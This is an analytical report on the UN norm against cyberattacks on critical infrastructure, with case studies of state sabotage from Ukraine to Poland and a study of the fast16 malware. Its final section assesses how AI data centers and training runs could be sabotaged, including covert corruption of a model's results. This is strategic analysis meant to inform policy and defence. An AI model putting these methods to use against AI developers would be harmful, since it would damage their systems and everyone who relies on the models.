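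States could remedy this by agreeing on a short list of sectors that nobody may attack. The United States was wary of this in its comments on a draft of the OEWG's report, because singling out some sectors could give them precedence and weaken the broader set of norms. The worry is fair, since an attacker might infer from a list of hospitals and waterworks that railways were less protected. But without such a list, an attacker cannot know from the norm in advance what is off-limits.

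### Does the norm apply in war?

In the same comments, the United States described the norms as standards for state behavior "during peacetime," but the text of norm (f) has no such limit. The norm's legal condition narrows this difference, because it restricts the norm to acts contrary to a state's obligations under international law. The law of armed conflict lets an army attack a military objective, subject to rules on proportionality and precaution. An army that lawfully disables a power station supplying an enemy air base therefore does not violate norm (f) under either reading.

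The two readings differ over unlawful attacks. An army that used malware to shut down a civilian hospital in wartime would break the law of armed conflict. It would also violate norm (f) as written, but not if the norm lapsed when the war began. In that case the victim would lose little, because it could still rely on the law of armed conflict, which is binding.

The G7 countries take a similar approach in a paper on carrying out the norms. They affirm norm (f), and several add that states' use of offensive cyber capabilities must comply with international law, including humanitarian law. In other words, they expect to have such capabilities and to use them in some circumstances.

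Pakistan, which had an expert in the 2015 group, called in July 2026 for clear international commitments that critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, must remain "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict." These commitments would go beyond the present law of war, under which a power station can be a lawful target. They would also go beyond norm (f), as Pakistan seems to recognize, since it spoke of commitments that states still need to establish.

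China long distrusted this discussion. According to Grigsby, Chinese officials in the GGE of 2012 and 2013 blocked any reference to the principles of humanitarian law because they thought it would legitimize armed conflict in cyberspace. The worry is understandable, but such conflict now happens anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the July 2026 meeting that digital operations in recent wars had interrupted electricity, transport, banking and water, even where they did no physical damage.

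### Should the norm be binding?

Russia and Cuba want binding rules. Cuba told the July meeting that voluntary norms depend on each state's political will and are only an intermediate step. Russia has sought a legal agreement for many years. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association, calls progress toward binding obligations the Global Mechanism's most important function and refers to Russia's concept for a UN convention. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*, a Russian newspaper article on the meeting, says that most Western governments, led by the United States, insist that any new rules remain voluntary. The United States had earlier asked the OEWG to delete a reference to "upgrading" the norms, in case it meant turning them into law.

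China's reading of the norm is harder to determine. It submitted a position paper to the Global Mechanism that calls on states not to damage other countries' critical infrastructure by cyber means, to prevent a cyber arms race and to write new international rules. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, mentions no legal condition on the call not to damage infrastructure and does not specify whether the new rules should be binding.

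Many other governments would rather implement the existing norms than develop new ones. The Pacific Islands Forum said its members were still identifying their critical infrastructure and building incident response teams. Brazil argued that states could do both at the same time, provided they did so by consensus and within the UN.

Putting the present wording of norm (f) into a treaty would not forbid any new conduct, because the norm covers only damage that already violates a state's legal duties. The treaty might create new procedures for complaints. Deleting the condition that the damage be unlawful would change far more than replacing "should" with "shall." A binding rule without that condition would protect critical infrastructure much better, and for that reason the states with the most capable military hackers would be the least likely to accept it.

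The scope of norm (f) depends heavily on how a state reads international law, as Iran's position shows. In a 2020 declaration, the General Staff of Iran's armed forces said that a deliberate cyber operation that threatens national security violates sovereignty, even if its effects are intangible, and that one causing grave and widespread material damage is a use of force. On this reading, norm (f) would cover almost any serious digital interference with Iranian infrastructure. Iran has still questioned the legitimacy of the norms.

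### The Global Mechanism in 2026

These disagreements continued in the Global Mechanism. At its organizational session in March 2026, Russia disputed how the UN had nominated the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, and insisted that states make every decision by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Iran and Russia also asked for changes to the agenda of future meetings. The session ended without agreement on that agenda or on who would lead the working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

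States did adopt an agenda when the first substantive plenary opened in New York on July 20, and they spent the first day and a half mostly discussing threats. Kommersant reports that China's representative accused an unnamed country, evidently the United States, of openly declaring that it would use cyber capabilities to destroy other states' critical infrastructure. The American representative promised to name the countries responsible for threats and began with Iran. EU members accused Russia of aggressive cyber operations, and a Russian diplomat called the charges fabricated. On the afternoon of July 21, Israel and Iran accused each other of violating international law, mostly over bombing and armed groups, until López asked delegates to keep to the agenda.

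The discussion of norms that followed was calmer. Speakers mostly wanted to help governments apply the existing eleven norms, and several hoped to finish a voluntary checklist of practical steps that the OEWG had drafted. South Africa proposed that one of the Mechanism's two thematic groups take up norms (f), (g) and (h) together in December, and Malawi also asked for close attention to them. Colombia invited states to publish their interpretations of particular norms. Interpretations of norm (f) would be especially useful, because a government publishing one would have to explain which attacks on infrastructure it considers lawful.

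Few governments seem eager to explain that. Italy cited norm (f) when it described using encryption to protect its own infrastructure, although norm (g) covers protection at home. Defense is easier to discuss in public because nobody has to admit to having offensive capabilities, and because poorer countries need help with it.

The thematic groups have a similar emphasis. The first, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary that UNIDIR staff prepared with AI tools and then checked. The second, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the basic capacities that states need to protect infrastructure and apply the UN framework. Neither group's title mentions restraint by attackers, so South Africa's proposal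 would fill a gap.

The groups cannot rewrite norm (f) over a government's objection. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the consensus rule effectively gives every state a veto. Even the choice of group leaders was disputed in July, when Nicaragua, Venezuela and others argued that all states should formally approve them instead of leaving the choice to López.

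López has since circulated two letters to prepare for the groups' first meetings, which are due to take place from December 7 to 11, 2026. The August 31 letter was about the groups' topics, and the September 10 letter was about a pool of experts to advise them.

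## Have states kept to the norm since 2015?

States have not kept to norm (f) consistently. The General Assembly endorsed the report containing it on December 23, 2015, and on the same day hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, which had sent an expert to the group that wrote the norm. Since then, governments have been accused of sabotaging a port, steelworks, ministries and heating plants abroad.

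It is harder to say how many of these operations violated the norm, because the norm covers only damage that breaches a state's international obligations. Nearly every accused government denies involvement, so it never has to explain why the act would have been legal. The accusers rarely mention norm (f).

### Sabotage outside open war

The first table leaves out operations during armed conflicts, when an attacker may claim that the target was a military objective. Operations between Israel and Iran are hard to classify this way, because the two had covertly sabotaged each other for years before they fought openly in 2025.

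| Case | Damage | Accusation | Did anyone cite norm (f)? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli water systems and an Iranian port, April and May 2020 | Brief interference with water controls; days of congestion at the port | Press reports blamed Iran for the first and Israel for the second | No known instance | The covert exchanges continued |
| Iranian steelworks, June 2022 | A fire and spilled molten steel, according to the hackers' video | A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed the attack; press reports linked it to Israel | No known instance | The group attacked Iranian fuel stations in 2023 |
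| Albania, July 2022 | Destroyed government data; disrupted public services | Albania and the United States blamed Iran | Yes, the United States | Albania cut diplomatic ties; US sanctions |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | None known; hidden access to US infrastructure | The United States and its allies blamed China | Not in the main US advisory | The FBI cleaned infected routers; China denied involvement |
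| Polish energy sector, December 2025 | Ruined controllers; a steam turbine briefly out of service | Poland, the EU and Britain blamed Russia | Only UN norms in general | EU and British sanctions in July 2026 |

Even the extent of the damage at the steelworks is uncertain. Khouzestan Steel stopped production, but its chief executive said staff had prevented serious harm to the plant. If the hackers' video is genuine, they used a cyberattack to break industrial equipment, which few attackers besides Stuxnet's makers are known to have done.

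The Polish case is better documented. On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency team, calls the aim purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers' built-in software and deleted system files. The grid operator lost remote contact with the sites, but they kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase data, but security software blocked their malware.

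Investigators later found that the attackers had achieved more at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They shut down its steam turbine and a water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). They got in through a private mobile network where a configuration error let any device reach any other. The plant's operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, and warns that the same error is common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

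An attack that mostly fails can still violate norm (f), because the norm depends on damage to infrastructure, not on whether anyone lost heating. The ruined controllers and the stopped turbine would be enough. The legal condition is also easier to meet here than in most cases because, on the more widely accepted view, physical damage in another state's territory breaches that state's sovereignty.

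Poland's prime minister soon said that everything pointed to groups directly linked to the Russian services, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*. Researchers disagreed about which service was responsible. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and routers to the group Berserk Bear, which the FBI has connected to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. ESET, a Slovak security company, linked the malware to Sandworm, a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* covers the dispute.

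On July 13, 2026, the EU and Britain both blamed Center 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* accuses it of sabotaging critical infrastructure and calls on Russia to adhere to the UN framework "and its norms," without singling one out. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) says that Russia's actions violated international law as well as established norms. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* calls the attack reckless and mentions neither. (It also warns that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, where the Polish investigators wrote of heat.)

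None of them named norm (f), which is odd because the case fits it so well. Perhaps they saw no need to, because the statements also covered years of espionage and other hostile activity. The sanctions were similarly broad. The EU listed nine people and four entities, and Britain listed 24 people and entities. Both announcements mention GRU officers among the targets, but neither mentions anyone from the FSB, so the FSB unit they blamed for the Polish attacks may have faced few consequences.

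### Albania and the American accusation

The United States cited the norm much more directly after the attack on Albania. On July 15, 2022, hackers disrupted government services that Albania had recently moved online. Citing Microsoft's findings, Axios (2022) reported that they stole data and used both ransomware and wipers, which permanently erase files. US agencies later said the hackers had been inside the network for about 14 months. The hackers made clear in their messages that they objected to Albania sheltering the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group.

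Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran on September 7, the first time any country had done so over a cyber conflict. The same day, the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) accused Iran of disregarding the norms of responsible peacetime behavior, including the one against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. It then repeated most of norm (f) almost word for word. Two days later, the US Treasury used the same language when it sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Imposes Sanctions On Iranian Ministry Over Cyberattack On NATO Ally Albania* (2022).

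The US statement left out the norm's legal condition, as the EU did four years later, and did not accuse Iran of breaking any law. That made the accusation simpler but incomplete. Albania could have argued that the attack was unlawful. The second Tallinn Manual records disagreement over whether destroying data is enough to violate sovereignty, but it accepts that a state may not interfere with another's inherently governmental functions. A long outage of tax or registry services might count as such interference.

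The White House also said that Albania "views impacted government networks as critical infrastructure." Albania was entitled to decide this for itself, but the claim would have been more persuasive if Albania had published a list of its critical infrastructure before the attack. Without one, Iran could complain that Albania had chosen the label afterward.

Other allies supported Albania more cautiously. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council Concerning the Malicious Cyber Activities* (2022) condemned the attack and acknowledged that Albania and some allies had blamed Iran. Iran rejected the accusation. Later in September, hackers attacked Albanian government systems again with similar tools, probably in retaliation for the public accusation and the diplomatic break, according to US agencies. Citing the norm helped the United States explain what Iran had done wrong but did not prevent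 a second attack within days.

### Volt Typhoon and access without damage

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest intelligence partners exposed a hacking group that they said worked for China and that Microsoft called Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into networks on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. In February 2024 US agencies added that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies did not report any sabotage.

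The intruders mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the computers, so little of what they did looked unusual. They hid their location by routing traffic through hundreds of outdated home and office routers. The FBI later removed their malware from those routers under a court order.

US agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis or war, partly because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying. A small water utility has few secrets that Beijing would want. China denied involvement, and its computer virus agency claimed that the United States had invented the story. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, at a closed meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If accurate, the report supports the American explanation.

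Norm (f) does not obviously cover access that nobody has yet used for sabotage. A utility may need months to search for intruders and replace equipment, which one could call impairment, but it may need to do the same after espionage, which the norm does not cover. A government that considers the intrusion a violation of sovereignty would still have to show that it damaged or impaired the infrastructure.

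States could extend the norm to preparations for sabotage, but the major powers would probably resist because they seem to make such preparations themselves. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. According to *Layered Ambiguity*, a 2026 commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before its raid on Caracas that January. In practice, both the United States and China appear to share Brown and Poellet's view that states may keep such access.

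The Volt Typhoon intrusions are therefore neither a clear violation of the norm nor good evidence of restraint. China may have refrained from sabotage out of respect for the norm, or it may be saving its access for a war over Taiwan.

### Sabotage during armed conflict

| Case | Damage | Accusation | Did anyone cite norm (f)? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 and December 2016 | Outages of up to several hours, then about an hour in part of Kyiv | Ukraine blamed Russia; the United States later blamed the GRU | No known instance at the time | US charges against six GRU officers in 2020 |
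| NotPetya, June 2017 | Erased data on computers in Ukraine and worldwide | The United States, Britain and others blamed the Russian military | Britain cited sovereignty instead | US sanctions in 2018 and the same 2020 charges |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | Power cuts during missile strikes | Security researchers blamed Sandworm | No known instance | The strikes on the grid continued |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Local power cuts of disputed cause | Unnamed US officials credited US hackers | No known instance | A divided Security Council meeting about the whole raid |

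Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and had backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine since that year, so the first two cases took place during an armed conflict, though Moscow denied fighting in it. Russia's best legal argument would have been that the grid was a military objective, but it could not make that argument without admitting that it was at war.

In the 2015 attack, the hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at their substations. They also overwrote the software in devices that the operators needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews restored the power within hours by operating the substation equipment by hand. The 2016 attack may have been more ambitious. Analysts at Dragos, an industrial security company, later argued that the attackers had tried to disable protective relays, so that restoring the power could physically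 damage equipment, but had made mistakes.

NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused more than $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. If Russia meant to harm only Ukraine, much of this damage was a side effect, and it is unclear whether side effects count as intentional under the norm. Britain accused Russia in February 2018 of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later, Britain's attorney general said he did not recognize a specific rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, so the accusation may have been political rather than legal.

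By 2022 Russia was openly invading Ukraine. RUSI describes how Sandworm timed cyberattacks that cut power to coincide with missile strikes, then used data-wiping malware to compound the damage. The missiles, which fall outside norm (f), did far more harm.

American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas on January 3, 2026. The raid may have included digital sabotage, but nobody outside the US government can be sure. Trump said that the city's lights had gone off "due to a certain expertise that we have." Former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* reports that unnamed officials also told the *New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power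 and disrupted radar.

But videos and photographs show physical damage at three or more substations, including bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. Experts who reviewed the images for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* thought this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer said the affected districts had lost power for a couple of hours, which the experts found consistent with a physical attack. When the article appeared, neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack.

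Norm (f) covers only acts that breach international law, so if American hackers did switch off part of the grid, whether they violated the norm would depend partly on whether the raid was legal. A grid that powers air defenses can be a military objective, but that does not give the attacker a right to use force. The University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights* argues that the United States had no such right, because it showed no evidence of an actual or imminent armed attack by Venezuela. On this view, shutting off the power by hacking would have violated the norm as part of an unlawful use of force. The US government could reply that the norm applies only in peacetime.

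### How governments use the law

In 2018, the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany published a study of whether governments accepted the rules in the two Tallinn Manuals. They examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared in 2013, including the hacks of Sony Pictures and the Las Vegas Sands casino company, the theft of US government personnel records, and Russia's interference in the 2016 US election.

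They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. States treated the law as optional and invoked it when that suited them. States also had one set of expectations for operations they acknowledged and another for those they did not. They tended to respond only to operations they considered serious, even when the rules would have allowed a response to lesser ones.

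The United States reacted differently to two of these hacks. It publicly blamed and punished North Korea for the attack on Sony. But after hackers stole background-check records on about 22 million people from the government's personnel office, officials suspected China, and President Obama declined to accuse it. The theft arguably did more harm than the Sony attack, but it was ordinary espionage, which Washington had little interest in calling illegal.

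The study is limited evidence about norm (f). Several of its cases involved no damage to infrastructure. No state has adopted the Tallinn manuals, and governments can ignore them without rejecting the law they describe. Efrony and Shany also predicted that a growing need for coordinated responses might make states view the rules more favorably. Responses did become more coordinated, and the EU's members and Britain accused Russia together after the Polish attacks, but none of the main statements explained which rule it had broken.

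### Do violations prove that the norm is dead?

CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece from March 2026, claims that the gap between what states have agreed on cybersecurity and what they do "has never been wider." Its main example is fraud compounds in Southeast Asia, not attacks on infrastructure, and it does not measure the gap in earlier years. Still, if states keep sabotaging infrastructure, norm (f) may no longer mean anything.

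The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in Nicaragua's 1986 case against the United States. It had to decide whether customary law could prohibit force when states used it so often. The court held that a rule can exist without perfect compliance, as long as states generally follow it and treat departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. It added that when a state seems to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule," even if the defense fails.

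A government that bombs its neighbor and calls it self-defense accepts that it needed a justification. The United States confirmed the general ban on force in this way when it reported its 2025 strikes on Natanz to the Security Council as self-defense, whether or not that claim was valid.

Denying an operation supports a rule much less than offering an excuse for it. Iran, for example, denied its attack on Albania rather than defending it as a lawful countermeasure. A denial could be a sign that the government thinks the act was wrong, but governments also deny operations to avoid retaliation or protect their methods, and they routinely deny even ordinary spying. A denial does little to weaken the rule either, because the government has not claimed a right to do what it denies doing.

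The Court's other test, whether states treat such acts as breaches, is more useful here because it depends on how other governments react. Hardly any reacted to Stuxnet. After the attacks on Albania and Poland, dozens of states condemned the sabotage, and some said that it violated UN norms. This is a real change since 2010, but the critics were nearly always the victim and its allies, and no Western government is known to have cited norm (f) on behalf of Iran's steelworks. States can invoke a norm against their rivals for decades without letting it limit their own conduct.

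The Court was discussing customary law, so its reasoning applies to a voluntary norm only by analogy. It applies directly to some of the legal rules on which norm (f) depends, and those rules are hard to weaken. Opinio Juris' *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition on the Use of Force?* (2026) notes that changing a customary rule takes practice that is "both extensive and virtually uniform," along with broad acceptance and little or no objection. The standard is even higher for changing the ban on aggression, from which no state may depart, and a few blackouts for which states denied responsibility fall far short of it.

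A voluntary norm is more fragile because states can abandon it without changing any law. The clearest sign that they had done so would be a government openly claiming the right to wreck another country's civilian infrastructure in peacetime, and other states responding with indifference. That has not happened. Trump's remark about Caracas comes closest, but he was boasting about a military raid and did not say what his forces had done to the grid.

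### Why has there not been more sabotage?

Governments have caused few known blackouts, considering how many of them employ hackers. Nobody can count the operations that victims never noticed or disclosed. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, an academic database, relies on public reports. It includes incidents with a political attacker or target, as well as attacks on critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible. It therefore counts a criminal gang locking a hospital's files as well as an intelligence service stopping a turbine, so its totals cover much more than violations of norm (f).

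Deterrence may limit the harm states do without preventing all of it. It could explain why destructive attacks have mostly hit Ukraine, Iran and Albania, while no state is known to have blacked out an American or Chinese city. But attackers still targeted Albania and Poland, which belong to NATO. They may have judged, correctly, that the alliance would not use force over lost data or damaged controllers.

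Sabotage is also difficult to carry out. In Albania, the hackers were inside the network for about 14 months, yet Microsoft estimated that they destroyed less than a tenth of it. RUSI adds that a neglected power grid may be easier to break into, but the effects are harder to contain because the system fails unpredictably. However, a configuration error was enough to expose the smaller Polish plant. Technical difficulty partly explains why there hasn't been more damage, but it doesn't show that any state followed the norm, because a state that tries to wreck a heating plant and fails has not shown restraint.

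Digital sabotage also has limited military value once a war has started. Patrick Miller, who runs a security firm for the electricity sector, asked CyberScoop why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyberattack. Bombs are more certain to work, according to RUSI, and using secret access tends to reveal it to the enemy. These points matter less in peacetime, when bombing would start a war and a deniable attack is more attractive.

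RUSI mentions that when Trump called off a strike on Iran in 2019, US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian intelligence systems instead. The Americans seem to have spared public utilities, as norm (f) recommends, but a government that only wanted to avoid escalation would probably have made the same choice.

Showing that the norm restrained a government would require a case in which that government had access to a foreign power grid, expected to gain from shutting it down, did not fear retaliation and still held back. It would also require a record of officials citing the norm as their reason, and governments usually keep such records secret.

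## How would digital sabotage of an AI data center differ from Stuxnet?

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, which Iran had to replace one by one. AI engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, so an attack that only stopped the computers would usually delay them by days. Destroying the computers would delay them for as long as it took to buy or rent replacements. The longest delays would probably come from corrupted results that nobody noticed. The closest historical parallel is fast16, malware from about 2005 that falsified simulations of nuclear explosions.

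### Damage, interruption and corruption

| Aim | Who suffers | Can the owner undo it? | Would the owner know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage equipment through power or cooling controls | The owner, its customers, perhaps neighbors on the same grid | Only by repairing or replacing hardware, which may take weeks or months | Yes, though it may look like an accident at first |
| Interrupt the computation | The owner, and users if the site also runs finished models | Almost entirely, by restarting from a saved copy | Almost at once |
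| Corrupt the results | The owner, and later anyone who relies on the model | Yes, if somebody finds the error and a clean copy survives | Perhaps never |

Damage and interruption overlap in practice. Modern processors slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure may stop the work without ruining the machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists nearby power plants as possible targets, and an attack on one could cut off power to a town that has nothing to do with AI.

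The same paper describes hackers secretly degrading a training run so that the finished model is disappointing, and compares this to Stuxnet. Both attacks depend on secrecy, but Stuxnet used false readings to hide physical damage, while the damage in a corrupted training run is the false result itself, as it was with fast16.

### What the fast16 code shows

The American security company SentinelOne published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026. It found that the main components carried build dates of July and August 2005. Specialists had known the name fast16 since 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed drivers, a type of low-level program, that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on."

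Someone uploaded a sample to a public malware-scanning site later that year. A SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to help decipher it, according to journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

The malware altered certain programs as the computer read them from its disk, so that they ran normally but produced wrong numbers. It also copied itself to other machines on the local network. SentinelOne points out that checking a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the errors, but an engineer who repeated it on another computer on the same network would probably have gotten the same wrong answer.

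SentinelOne had three candidates for the targeted software, including a Chinese program for designing buildings and a Portuguese one for modeling water. It thought the errors might waste scientists' time or even contribute to catastrophic failures in what they built. The next month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it can pass 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core. Symantec concludes that the attackers were almost certainly sabotaging nuclear weapons research.

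What the victims saw is less clear. Zetter reports that fast16 made successful simulations look like failures by showing too little pressure in the core. David Albright, whose Institute for Science and International Security worked with her and Symantec, thinks the engineers would have added explosives or reworked their calculations to fix a problem that did not exist. Symantec says the results may have shown a false failure, a false success or just odd numbers. In its own test, the simulated material compressed more than it should have.

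Albright suggests that engineers would not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 percent unusual. Some of the changes were larger than that. One routine lowered the reported pressure gradually, from its true value at a density of 30 to 1 percent of the true value at 60. If the decline was linear, the share of the true pressure that the engineers saw at density d was

1 − 0.99 × (d − 30) / 30

which at a density of 33 comes to about 0.90. The figure was already 10 percent too low, and it got worse from there. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed, because the malware changed individual values and left related ones inconsistent with them.

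Some evidence suggests that somebody did notice. Fast16 contained instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added instructions for an older version after those for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers wrongly blamed the new release and went back to the old one, and the attackers then targeted that version too. One of Symantec's researchers told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

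Albright doubts that the false numbers ever reached real hardware. He thinks the damage was wasted time and money, and low morale, much like the effect Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers wanted at Natanz.

### Who made fast16, and against whom?

The code does not show who wrote it or where anyone used it, and no victim has come forward. But the NSA's list and the support for so many software versions suggest that someone used it, probably for years.

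The main evidence that the United States or an ally made fast16 is the NSA's list, which shows that the agency knew about the tool and wanted NSA operators to leave it alone. American or allied authorship would explain this, but the list was also meant to avoid clashes with other states' hackers, so the NSA could have known about fast16 without owning it. SentinelOne and Symantec both describe fast16 as the work of a highly skilled team and name no country. Zetter thinks the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a blog post published before Symantec's findings, calls it "probably US in origin" and says without qualification that somebody deployed it against Iran.

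Antiy, a Chinese security company, also treats fast16 as an American operation. Its *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* claims that even the timing of SentinelOne's report served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. The account is partisan and assumes that the Chinese building program was a target, which Symantec did not confirm. SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but Antiy is right that this is the gap to Stuxnet's exposure in 2010. The early version of Stuxnet existed by 2007, and according to Zetter its makers had registered their servers in November 2005, so the two projects probably overlapped.

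Iran is the most likely target. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) published a schematic of an implosion weapon from the Amad Plan, Iran's crash nuclear weapons program of the early 2000s. Albright says academic papers show that Iranians were using both simulation programs at the time. US intelligence agencies, however, judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Albright believes a smaller weapons effort continued using only computer simulations, which would have made them unusually important.

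Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target, but Albright is more careful, saying he "cannot exclude" North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, which Homeland Security Newswire republished as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran "a Credible Target" in its headline. That seems about right, because the code is good evidence of what kind of work the attackers wanted to spoil but much weaker evidence of which country was doing that work.

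### How much work would a training run lose?

Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the engineers save a copy every hour. An attacker shuts the computers down at a random moment, and the engineers need two days to remove the intruder and restart. If T is the time between copies and R the time needed to restart, the expected delay is

T/2 + R = 0.5 + 48 = 48.5 hours

or about 2 percent of the run. Almost all of this is repair time, so saving copies more often would hardly help.

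Now suppose the attacker introduces an error on day 20 and nobody notices until the final tests on day 90. The engineers spend two weeks finding the cause. If they still have a clean copy from day 20, they have to repeat 70 days of work, and the total delay is 84 days, about forty times as long as in the first case. If they have deleted the early copies, or cannot tell when the trouble began, they have to start over and lose 104 days.

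These numbers are only assumptions, but the gap depends mostly on how long the error goes unnoticed. If the engineers tested the model every five days and the first test caught the error, they would lose at most five days of computing, plus the two weeks of investigation. Regular testing makes this kind of sabotage difficult. Ordinary tests measure the abilities that a rival would most want to impair, so they would probably reveal an error that badly weakens the model. A smaller error could escape the tests, but it may also do too little damage to matter.

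However, developers who notice a problem may not recognize it as sabotage. Training runs can also go badly for innocent reasons, such as poor data or badly chosen settings, so a team could spend months adjusting its methods, as the victims of fast16 may have done. AI developers have some protection because they often use small runs to predict how a large one should go, and they can repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy on separate machines. This applies SentinelOne's remedy without repeating the whole run, though small numerical differences between machines can make the results harder to compare.

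### How an AI project compares with Natanz

Iran's enrichment program was an unusually concentrated target. In 2009 nearly all of its working centrifuges were in one plant, and all were of the same fragile type. An AI developer may also train its largest model at a single site, but a big company usually has other sites or can rent computers.

Concentration also depends on how developers make progress. They first pre-train a model in a long run on enormous amounts of data, then improve it with shorter post-training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that large pre-training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that a rival might get little warning of a dangerous advance that needed only a little post-training of an existing model. By contrast, enriching enough uranium for a bomb with IR-1 centrifuges required far more space than a few rooms.

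Both centrifuges and AI processors are easier to replace than they look. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges, and commercial suppliers can quickly replace a few thousand AI processors if the buyer is important enough. Replacing a whole data center would be much harder because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and other customers are already waiting for them.

The biggest difference is that an AI developer can back up its model weights. Iran could not restore a broken rotor or a lost kilogram of enriched uranium from a copy, but a developer that keeps its finished weights in three places will still have them after a fire at one. Sabotage is therefore a poor way to deprive a developer of a finished model, although backups only help if they are out of the intruder's reach and were made before any corruption.

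Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz. An AI data center's buildings might be easier to study, because much of the power and cooling equipment is commercial. The training process would be harder to study, because engineers constantly change their code and data, and an outsider would need current knowledge to predict what an alteration would do. Fast16's developers apparently had to keep up with their victims' software for years, even though anyone could buy that software.

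Bystanders are more exposed in the AI case. Stuxnet's sabotage routines stayed inactive on almost every computer it infected, and Fast16 did not even spread outside the local network. An AI data center may be running finished models for hospitals, banks and millions of other users while it trains a new one, so an attacker who cut its power would interrupt service to all of them. Undetected corruption of a model could also harm people the attacker had never considered, because a company may sell the faulty model to anyone, whereas a nuclear engineer's false simulation stays in the laboratory.

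### Could sabotage delay a rival for long?

For the MAIM proposal to work, sabotage must do more than waste a rival's money. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a version in which countries would forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.

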